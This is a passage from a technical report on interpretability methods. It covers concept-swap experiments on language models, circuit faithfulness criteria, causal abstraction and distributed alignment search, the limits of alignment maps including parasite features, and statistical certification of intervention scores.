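We can now exchange France and China. The best fit to F + K using those two words is 2/3 of France and −1/3 of China. Swapping these amounts subtracts one France and adds one China, which changes the state by C − F and gives C + K, exactly Beijing. The swap succeeds even though the model never computed the country.

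On this reading, exchanging Paris and Beijing also turns F + K into C + K. Both swaps make the same change, so they should work at the same layers. If the model instead takes two steps, swapping the country should work only before the model has used it to find the capital, and swapping the capital should become effective later. Gurnee and colleagues compared the two kinds of swap in Sonnet 4.5 on the trials where they succeeded. Swapping the intermediate took effect a median of about 17 percent earlier in the network than swapping the answer.

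That is good evidence against the additive reading as a general explanation. But the result is a median, so the model may still add the parts directly on some questions, and Khandelwal and Pavlick's film task shows no sign of an intermediate. A model may also use both routes on the same prompt, as in the attribution graph for the capital of the state containing Dallas, which had a shortcut alongside the route through Texas.

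Another of Gurnee and colleagues' examples is hard to explain by addition. The prompt contained a series of choices between A and B, ending in A, and said that the last outcome had made the model happy or sad. The model had to answer with one letter, either repeating its last choice or switching. The lens showed words such as "repeat" in the happy case and "switch" in the sad one, and exchanging them reversed the answer in both cases. "Switch" has no fixed association with the letter B. It leads to B only if the previous choice was A, so the model had to combine the plan with the history.

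A similar swap changed a planned rhyme. After "The soldier marched into the night", the model was going to end the next line with "coming fight". Swapping "fight" and "light" made the model write "morning light" instead, so the planned last word also affected the word before it.

Another example, with an answer in Chinese, is less conclusive. When asked for the opposite of "small", the model represented the English words "big" and "bigger" in its middle layers, and swapping them with "long" and "longer" changed its answer to the Chinese word for "long". The model may have found the answer in English and then translated it. Alternatively, if words with the same meaning in two languages have similar directions, the swap may have edited the Chinese answer itself.

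### Intermediate results in order

Arithmetic allows a test with more than one intermediate step. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", and it correctly answered 49. The steps give 21, then 42, then 49. In the J-lens, none of these numbers ranked high in the first third of the network. All three then rose in the rankings together before separating. The number 21 reached first place around 71% of the way through the network, 42 about eight percentage points later, and 49 only in the final layers.

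The early rise of all three numbers is hard to interpret, because it could reflect partial results or just a prompt about numbers. The order in which they reached first place is more informative, since a model that had memorised the sum would not need to represent 21 and then 42. Activation patching also showed that each result affects the answer at the depth where it reached first place.

If multi-step answers depend on such intermediates, removing them should harm those answers more than simpler ones. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position in Sonnet 4.5, sparing those for words the model was already likely to output. Removing them across the widest range of layers reduced accuracy on the two-step questions to almost zero. Accuracy on multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment judgements hardly changed. Accuracy on school maths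 problems also fell much less when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly, perhaps because it could read the intermediate results from its own text instead of holding them in its activations.

### One swap for many questions

Showing that a model combines meanings systematically takes evidence from more than one question. If many computations can use the same representation of France, replacing it with the representation of China should change the capital to Beijing, the language to Chinese and the continent to Asia. That single replacement should not work for all three questions if the model has memorised how to answer each one separately.

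Gurnee and colleagues tested 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and number words. For each kind, they tried 12 replacements, using the same pair of J-lens directions regardless of the question. The correct new answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials (40%), and in 101 (53%) when they doubled the strength of the change. Wang and Reid got 80 of 192 (42%) on Qwen3.6-27B.

A phrase book could not explain even a 40% success rate, because the researchers used the same replacement for every question. The vector for China affects the answer in the way each question requires, which is much of what Fodor and Pylyshyn expected from the parts of a thought. But these tests don't check whether the model tracks roles, which their examples depended on. Replacing France with China puts a new filler in the same role, whereas "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" have the same fillers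 in swapped roles, so a model could pass every test and still confuse those two sentences.

The success rate is also too low to show that the model always works this way. In Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense, a speaker who understands one of the two sentences always understands the other.

### When a swap fails

Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. They also tended to fail when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-lens before the intervention, which Gurnee and colleagues measured by the cosine similarity between the activation and the concept's vector. For small numbers, they suggest two explanations that a failed swap can't distinguish. The model may compute with small numbers outside the part of its activations that the lens covers, or it may represent them along different directions from the J-lens vectors for the number words.

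A swap can also fail because the model has another source for the same information. Gurnee and colleagues showed Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" and "French" while it read the question. The model then said the passage was in French, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as an author in that language, and gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish, and it still noticed when someone had inserted a French sentence. "Spanish" was equally visible in the lens in all these tasks, so its presence didn't indicate which tasks used it.

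Counting characters gave a similar result. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed the model's stated length for a line from 46 to 65. When asked which letter the number begins with, the model changed its answer from F to S. But the swap did not change where the model broke the line when it continued the text. If the researchers had tested only that behaviour, they might have concluded that the model did not track the length.

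Later computation can undo a swap too. When Wang and Reid swapped the concept only in the second of Ouro-2.6B's four passes through its layers, the model gave the expected answer in 21% of trials, compared with 38% when they swapped it in every pass from the second onwards. In the trials that failed, the new answer typically rose to seventh place by the end of the second pass and then fell to 44th, while the original answer returned to first. Doubling the strength of the edit helped in Claude but cut the success rate in Ouro from 38% to 7%.

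Deleting a concept can have less effect than replacing it. In Qwen3.6-27B, Wang and Reid removed the direction for the concept in the question, and 26 of 36 correct answers stayed correct. Removing an unrelated word's direction changed none of the 36. The 26 answers may have stayed correct because the rest of the activation still identified the concept, or because the model reached the answer by a direct route.

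Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by building the concept's direction from average activations, as Gurnee and colleagues did for the two-step questions, and repeating the failed swap with it. If the new direction works, the J-lens vector was a poor match for the concept. If it also fails, even when applied in all the relevant layers, a direct route becomes more likely. They could then look for that route by testing whether the words in the question affect the answer when the intermediate is held fixed.

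## When an account of a model's reasoning is faithful

An account of how a model reached its answer is faithful if it describes what the model did, and plausible if it convinces people. Jacovi and Goldberg argued in 2020 that researchers should keep the two apart. Suppose a reward model gives a higher score to the longer and more polite of two answers. "It scored higher because it was polite" is a plausible explanation, but it isn't faithful if a rude answer of the same length would have scored just as high. Conversely, a list of thousands of neurons and their weights might be faithful but not plausible.

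One can test plausibility by asking readers. Testing faithfulness takes experiments on the model, and researchers disagree about which experiments are enough.

### Criteria for a circuit

If the account is a circuit C, researchers usually judge it by three criteria. Let M be the full model, and let F(C) be its performance when they replace all activations outside C with activations from other inputs.

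- Sufficiency: F(C) is close to F(M), so the circuit produces the behaviour without the rest of the model.
- Completeness: for any set of components K, removing K from the circuit and removing K from the full model leave about the same performance.
- Minimality: every component of C matters, at least once some other components are missing.

Suppose a model answers correctly if component A or component B is active, both are active, and component E does nothing.

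| Circuit | Sufficient | Complete | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | Yes |
| A and B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A, B and E | Yes | Yes | No |

The circuit with only A is incomplete because removing A breaks the circuit but not the full model. In the circuit with A and B, removing A has an effect only once B is gone, as with the earlier OR gate. This is why the definition of minimality refers to other missing components.

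The circuit benchmark scores described earlier measure sufficiency. Completeness is harder to test because there are too many possible sets K to try. Even a circuit that meets all three criteria shows only which parts matter, not what they compute.

### Agreement and validity

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) proposes two conditions that apply to any method of assigning credit, whether to words, features or components.

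Agreement requires the credits to predict the effects of interventions. If Δ is the observed change in a logit and Δ̂ is the change the credits imply, |Δ − Δ̂| must not exceed a stated tolerance. In the earlier normalisation example, the MLP block's contribution was 1.53, but removing the block lowered the score by only 0.83. The difference is 0.70, so the contribution fails this test for any tolerance below 0.70.

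An intervention is valid only if the model was trained on interventions of the same kind. Blanking out a word is valid for a model that learned by filling in blanks, but for other models the result may only show how they respond to unfamiliar input. Taken literally, this condition excludes most patching experiments in this report, because developers don't normally train language models on patched activations. A weaker version, requiring patched states to resemble ordinary ones, is probably more useful for existing models.

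Guide Labs, the company behind the proposal, built Steerling-8B to meet these conditions. The model passes its final activation through a layer of named concepts, and the concepts' contributions plus a reported remainder add up exactly to each logit. Madsen and colleagues add three conditions for such a model: the credited variables must be part of the computation that produces the output, their descriptions must be accurate, and together they must account for a stated share of the prediction. Accurate descriptions are a separate condition because a concept labelled "sports" might also carry information about gender. Its contribution would still correctly predict the effect of changing it, but the label would be misleading.

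Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. But its guarantee covers only the final step, so the exact sum doesn't explain how the earlier layers computed which concepts were present.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction sets a stricter test for accounts that describe a whole procedure. An algorithm H abstracts a network L if there is a map τ from the network's states to the values of the algorithm's variables, and a map ω from interventions on the network to interventions on the algorithm, such that

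τ(result of running L under i) = result of running H under ω(i)

for every intervention i that ω covers. Changing the network and then translating the result must give the same values as making the corresponding change in the algorithm.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task from psychology. Given two pairs of items, one has to decide whether the pairs are alike in being equal or unequal. The answer is yes for (1, 1) and (0, 0), where both pairs are equal, and for (1, 0) and (0, 1), where both are unequal. It is no for (1, 0) and (1, 1). An obvious algorithm has three steps:

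1. B₁ = 1 if x₁ = x₂, otherwise 0.
2. B₂ = 1 if x₃ = x₄, otherwise 0.
3. C = 1 ("yes") if B₁ = B₂, otherwise 0.

Their hand-built network has two layers of four units and an output y. ReLU sets negative values to zero.

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

k₁ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), k₂ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂), k₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂), k₄ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄)

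y = ReLU(k₁ + k₂ − 0.99k₃ − 0.99k₄)

The network's answer is yes if y is 0 and no if y is positive. The alignment assigns h₁ and h₂ to B₁, which is 1 when the two units are equal, and assigns h₃ and h₄ to B₂ in the same way. The four k units correspond to nothing in the algorithm.

The table shows two ordinary runs and one interchange intervention, which inserts the second run's values of h₃ and h₄ into the first run.

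| Run | Input | h | k | y | Network | B₁, B₂ | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.01 | No | 0, 1 | No |
| Second | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0.01 | No | 1, 0 | No |
| First, with h₃ and h₄ from the second | (1, 0, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | Yes | 0, 0 | Yes |

In the last row, the sum inside the final ReLU is −1.98, so y is 0. Both ordinary runs give "no", but under the algorithm, combining the first run's B₁ with the second run's B₂ should give "yes", and the network does output "yes". The intervention can't have worked by copying a finished answer, since neither run contained a "yes".

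For inputs of 0 and 1, this holds for every interchange. The k units depend only on h₁ + h₂ and h₃ + h₄, and each sum is 0 for an equal pair and 1 for an unequal one. In all four resulting cases, the output y is 0 when the sums match and 0.01 when they differ, as the algorithm requires.

### Searching for an alignment

Researchers can't expect a trained network to keep each variable in its own neurons. Suppose a layer with two neurons stores p along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and q along (−0.8, 0.6). An input with p = 1 and q = 0 gives the activation (0.6, 0.8), and one with p = 0 and q = 1 gives (−0.8, 0.6). Copying the first neuron's value from the second activation into the first activation gives (−0.8, 0.8), for which p = 0.16 and q = 1.12, so the swap changes both variables. Researchers can swap p alone if they first rotate the activations so that p and q become separate coordinates.

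Distributed alignment search, or DAS, learns such a rotation. After choosing an algorithm, a layer and the number of coordinates for each variable, a researcher repeats these steps:

1. Take two inputs and calculate what the algorithm would output if one of its variables had the value from the other input.
2. Rotate both of the network's activations, swap the coordinates assigned to that variable, and rotate the result back.
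3. Run the remaining layers on it.
4. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent to make the algorithm's output more likely, leaving the network's weights unchanged.

The result is an alignment map. Its score on new pairs of inputs is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interventions after which the network gives the same output as the algorithm. In the hand-built network, the IIA is 100% without any rotation. According to Geiger and colleagues, earlier work on a network trained on the equality task found no match between the algorithm's variables and sets of neurons, but found one after a rotation.

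### A theorem that makes the test trivial

A rotation is a modest change of coordinates, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible one. Geiger and colleagues use a second circuit to show how much this permits. The circuit computes D₁, which represents whether the first two inputs are equal, and computes D₂, the final answer, directly from all four inputs. It outputs D₂ and never uses D₁.

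One can nevertheless translate this circuit into the three-step algorithm by setting B₁ = D₁ and defining B₂ as 1 if D₁ = D₂ and 0 otherwise. This translation is reversible and always gives the right values, but it causes a problem for interventions. Setting B₁ to 0 requires setting D₁ to 0 and also rewiring D₂ to indicate whether x₃ and x₄ differ. The rewiring then performs computation that the algorithm is supposed to perform.

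Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that something similar is possible in general. If the alignment map can be any reversible function, then any algorithm is an abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

1. The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for texts of finite length.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
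4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
5. On ordinary inputs, the network gives the same answers as the algorithm.

The theorem covers only interchange interventions, including those that use values from earlier interchanges. Researchers normally run this version of the test.

The proof constructs a map that works like a lookup table. Since different inputs produce different activations, each activation identifies its input. There are only countably many activations, so the map can encode each one so that every coordinate of the code identifies the whole activation. The coordinate assigned to B₂ then determines the value of B₂, along with everything else about the input.

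Without an intervention, the map turns the code back into the original activation, and the network answers correctly by the fifth condition. After an interchange, the coordinates come from different inputs, a combination that no ordinary run produces. The map can therefore decode it into any unused activation, and it uses one that leads to the algorithm's answer. Such an activation exists by the third condition. In the example above, the map would compute "yes" from B₁ in the first run and B₂ in the second, then give the network an activation that produces this answer, so the map would do the reasoning instead of the network.

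### Perfect scores on untrained models

The theorem doesn't guarantee that training can find such a map, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether it could. They replaced the rotation in DAS with a reversible neural network and applied the method to open language models from the Pythia family with 31 to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete a sentence with the right name, as in the earlier example about Mary and John. The algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the first or second name is repeated.

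The map reached an IIA of 100% on Pythia models with random weights. These models couldn't do the task, so the map can't have revealed how they solve it. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it applies only to networks that answer correctly.

In a small network trained on the equality task, rotations worked well in the early layers but much less well in the third, which suggests that the two separate judgements are no longer easy to access there. The non-linear map removed this difference, giving nearly perfect IIA in every layer. However, it also gave IIA above 80% on untrained versions of the network.

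Failure to find an alignment is weak evidence that none exists. For an algorithm that stores the first item and then computes the answer in one step, IIA stayed at about 50% with every kind of map, but further experiments suggested that a larger map would have succeeded.

### Restricting the map or testing it on new cases

One reply is to allow only simple maps, usually linear ones. Results on Pythia give this some support. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. A rotation's IIA rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy, though it was sometimes higher, whereas an eight-layer non-linear map scored almost perfectly from the start. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but can't formally justify preferring simple maps.

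Restricting the map can also miss real structure. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks that store a sequence of symbols by giving each position a different order of magnitude, and no linear map can separate these positions. They also report that nobody had found a causal variable with a non-linear encoding in a pretrained large language model, so a restricted map may miss little in practice. Probes involve a similar tradeoff, since a more flexible classifier finds more information but may compute more of it itself instead of reading it from the model's representations.

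Another restriction limits which coordinates a map may mix. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) study representations in which each concept has its own block of coordinates. They prove that a change of coordinates is guaranteed to preserve every abstraction built on those blocks only if it acts within each block and then, at most, rearranges the coordinates. In the equality network, replacing h₁ and h₂ with their sum and difference would preserve these abstractions.

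Mixing blocks can turn a simple intervention into a complicated one. Suppose two variables are each 0 or 1, and we replace the first with a coordinate that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, leaving the second unchanged. To set the original first variable to 0, we now have to copy the second coordinate into the first instead of setting the first to a fixed value. The circuit with the unused judgement required the same kind of rewiring.

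Geiger and colleagues instead accept that the theorem's strange maps count as implementations, because such maps do give complete control over the network. But they argue that an implementation explains a system only if it helps predict behaviour nobody has yet observed. Researchers see only a small sample of what a system does, often want to know how it will behave after more training, and rarely have an exact definition of the task.

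For example, suppose a child solves the equality task with shapes and faces, and we explain this with the three-step algorithm. If the child can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, the algorithm predicts that the child will solve the task with arrows too. If the child fails with arrows, B₂ represented at most "same facial expression", not sameness in general.

This test catches at least some of the trivial maps. When Sutter and colleagues trained their map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, IIA was low. The original test sentences were also new, but they used names from the training sentences. Whether the map passes therefore depends on what counts as a new case, and a researcher has to choose cases that the explanation ought to cover.

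*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) lists three further safeguards: giving each variable a separate part of the network, penalising maps that ignore causal influences, and intervening on several variables at once. According to the paper, these reduce the problem but do not eliminate it.

### Parasite features

Even linear maps can produce a false match. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) begins with a thought experiment about an ordinary English model that continues both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" with "is". Researchers add one neuron that is negative for a masculine subject and positive for a feminine one. Because the neuron has no outgoing connections, the new model behaves exactly like the old one on every input.

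Suppose an activation has two coordinates, one for the new gender neuron and one for the direction that controls verb number. The model writes "are" if the verb-number coordinate is positive and "is" if it is negative.

- The man's sentence gives (−3, −1).
- The woman's sentence gives (3, −1).

A researcher now swaps the component along (1, 1), the direction halfway between the two neurons' axes. The woman's activation minus the man's is (6, 0), whose component along (1, 1) is (3, 3). Adding this to the man's activation gives (0, 2), so the model writes "are". Swapping the gender neuron alone would have given (3, −1) and left the verb as "is". The swap along (1, 1) wrongly suggests that the model makes the verb plural when the subject is a woman.

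A parasite feature combines two directions that the model uses independently or not at all. One direction separates the inputs, in this case by gender, and the other steers the output. The alignment map uses the difference between inputs along the first direction to push the activation along the second.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever the inputs form two tight, well-separated groups along one direction and another direction can steer the output. The spread within each group must be small enough, compared with the distance from the steering threshold, that swaps within a group don't change the output. A similar theorem with stricter conditions covers rotations, so restricting DAS to rotations doesn't solve the problem.

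### Gender, number and a carried one

Even without added neurons, real models have many directions that separate inputs without affecting a given output. Sutter, Yao and colleagues looked for parasite features with a map slightly more flexible than a rotation. The map rotates the activation and then applies a linear transformation to two of the resulting coordinates.

In Pythia 1B, the map was trained to make the subject's gender control the verb's number. Interventions through the map strongly shifted the model between singular and plural verbs, even though nobody would expect a competent model of English to contain this rule.

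The experiment on addition is more worrying because researchers had already proposed the feature it seemed to reveal. To add 27 and 64, a person adds 7 and 4, writes 1 and carries 1 to the tens. The benchmark *MIB* suggests that a model might have a variable for the carried 1. If so, replacing its value with the one from 18 + 11, where nothing carries, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Researchers using rotations had failed to find such a variable in Llama 3.1 8B, which answers over 99% of these sums correctly. The more flexible map produced the expected changes with high accuracy.

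To find out what the map had used, Sutter, Yao and colleagues moved activations to points throughout the two-dimensional space it had selected and recorded the outputs. Ordinary prompts with a carry were separated from those without one along one diagonal, in a region where the answer stayed correct. The areas where moving an activation added 10 to the answer were separated from those where it subtracted 10 along the other diagonal. Before an intervention, a prompt's position along the first diagonal made no difference to the answer. In ordinary subject-verb agreement, however, prompts with singular subjects and prompts with plural subjects each already lay in the area that produces their own verb form.

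Removing both dimensions from the model's activations lowered its accuracy on addition from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random pairs of dimensions gave an average accuracy of 99.12%. Self-repair could hide some of the damage, but the small drop and the layout of the prompts suggest that Llama makes little use of this feature when it adds. Llama might still represent the carried one elsewhere or in another form.

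The direction thought to represent carrying could also shift answers by amounts other than 10. If it can lower an answer by 3 as easily as by 10, then the fact that it can lower an answer by 10 is poor evidence that it represents carrying.

In 2024, Makelov and colleagues described interpretability illusions, in which a patch combines two directions. The first separates inputs but has no effect on the output, while the second is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but doesn't vary on ordinary inputs. They considered the result unfaithful because it relies on parts of the activation that later layers ignore. Wu and colleagues replied that faithful representations can also include parts that later layers ignore. For example, if a model writes a feature along (1, 1) and the next layer reads only the first number, the second number is unused, but the feature is still real.

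Parasite features avoid part of this dispute, because the model can routinely use the steering direction, and the separating direction can matter for other tasks. The objection is that the model doesn't connect the two directions. But Sutter, Yao and colleagues have no general definition of when two directions are independent, and rely on signs such as the layout of the prompts or the lack of a relation between the concepts. These signs are convincing for gender and verb number, but will be harder to apply to concepts that often go together, such as politeness and length in a reward model.

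### Several accounts can pass the same tests

Two incompatible accounts can also both pass the test. The three-step algorithm and the circuit with the unused judgement can each be translated into the other, so a system that implements one also implements the other if the test allows that translation. But only the algorithm uses the judgement of the first pair to reach the answer.

Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that the problem is general. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) summarises their result as showing that one algorithm can match several circuits and one circuit can match several algorithms. This affects both researchers who start from an algorithm and look for it in the network and those who find a circuit and then interpret it. Matching an algorithm is therefore necessary for an explanation but doesn't show that the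 model uses that algorithm.

Sun and Toneva suggest asking whether two models work in the same way, a narrower question that doesn't require describing how either works. They make variants of each model by changing parts that don't affect its behaviour, then check whether a model's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other model. The score, called congruity, is close to 1 if this comparison doesn't distinguish the two models, and 0 if each model always resembles its own variants more.

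To test this, researchers wrote six algorithms for deciding whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10 and built 100 transformers for each. Four of the algorithms sort the numbers, and two look for duplicates by counting. All 600 transformers were at least 96% accurate, so their answers alone would hardly distinguish them. The average congruity was 0.43 among the four sorting algorithms but 0.01 between sorting and counting.

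On the task of completing a sentence with the right name, congruity averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family and 0.13 between the two. This fits earlier findings that the two families use different circuits. The method can rule out a shared explanation, but it can't show which of several explanations of one model is correct. It also depends on having correctly identified the parts that don't matter.

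### How certain a score is

Researchers often report IIA or a patching effect as a single number from a few thousand interventions. They may check the results as they come in, look for failures, and stop when the number looks good. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) proposes a way to attach guarantees to such scores.

A researcher first states which inputs and which interventions the claim covers, and with what probabilities. The true score is then the average over that whole population. For scores between 0 and 1 and a fixed number of independent tests n, Hoeffding's inequality gives

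|measured average − true average| ≤ √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. With 1,000 tests and 95% confidence, the margin is 4.3 percentage points.

This guarantee fails if the researcher keeps checking the results and stops when they look favourable. To correct for this, the researcher can divide the allowed error δ among all possible stopping points, giving 6δ/(π²n²) to the n-th test. These amounts add up to δ, so the margins hold at every point at once, but the margin after 1,000 tests grows to 9.5 points. A more elaborate method narrows the margin when the scores vary little, and needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests in Asiaee's experiments. The researcher may also concentrate on interventions that are likely to fail, as long as the average gives them correspondingly less weight.

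Asiaee tested simplified versions of an image classifier that kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer. With a fixed probability, the test replaced each remaining unit's value with that unit's value for another image. For the best method, the simplified and original networks agreed 99.0% of the time when the probability was 10%, and 64 tests were enough to certify agreement of at least 90%. When the probability was 50%, agreement fell to 68.9%. A claim that a simplified model is faithful therefore means little unless it specifies the interventions used to test it.

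In GPT-2 Small, a circuit of 13 attention heads recovered 97.2% of the name-completion behaviour, and a circuit of 3 heads recovered 96.4%. Both were certified as recovering at least 95%, after 357 and 840 tests respectively. The certificates don't show which circuit explains the behaviour better. Asiaee stresses that the method makes an estimate reliable but can't establish that the abstraction captures the right causal structure. The method could equally certify the perfect scores on untrained Pythia models.

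### What a faithful account of composition would have to show

The table applies the criteria to the earlier claim that a model answers "eight" by identifying the spider and then recalling how many legs it has.

| Criterion | What the account must show |
|---|---|
| Sufficiency | The states for "spider" and "legs", and the parts that combine them, still produce "eight" when everything else comes from other prompts |
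| Completeness | Damaging the described route harms the full model as much as the account predicts, so any shortcut from "webs" to "eight" is part of the account |
| Minimality | Every state in the account matters, at least when a backup is missing |
| Agreement | The account predicts each new answer before the swap: "ant" gives "six", and "octopus" leaves "eight" unchanged |
| Validity | The state after a swap resembles one that the model produces for a real prompt about ants |
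| A real variable | Ordinary prompts about ants already lie where the swap moves prompts about spiders |
| Generalisation | An alignment found on some questions and animals also works on others |
| Comparison with rivals | The results differ from those expected if the model adds associations directly or has memorised the answer |

The swaps described in the previous section give the best evidence on agreement. They succeeded 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5. If that rate came from 50 independent trials, Hoeffding's inequality would give a margin of 19 percentage points, so the true rate could be from about 51% to 89%. Using the same pair of directions for many questions tests whether the result generalises, and those swaps succeeded 40% of the time. Swaps of the country and swaps of its capital differ in timing, which is evidence against the rival account that the model only adds associations.

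Accounts of a model's reasoning are weakest on completeness. Qwen3.6-27B still gave most of its correct answers after Wang and Reid deleted the direction for the concept in the question, so an account that mentions only that direction leaves out whatever produced those answers.

Testing composition also requires swapping several parts at once, as one can in the equality network. On "The capital of France is", replacing France with China should give "Beijing", replacing "capital" with "language" should give "French", and making both changes should give "Chinese". If each swap worked alone but the two failed together, the account would identify two ways to control the answer but not how the model combines the two parts. For sentences such as "dog bites man", the test would also have to exchange the two roles while keeping the same words, and the account would have to predict every answer that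 depends on who bit whom.
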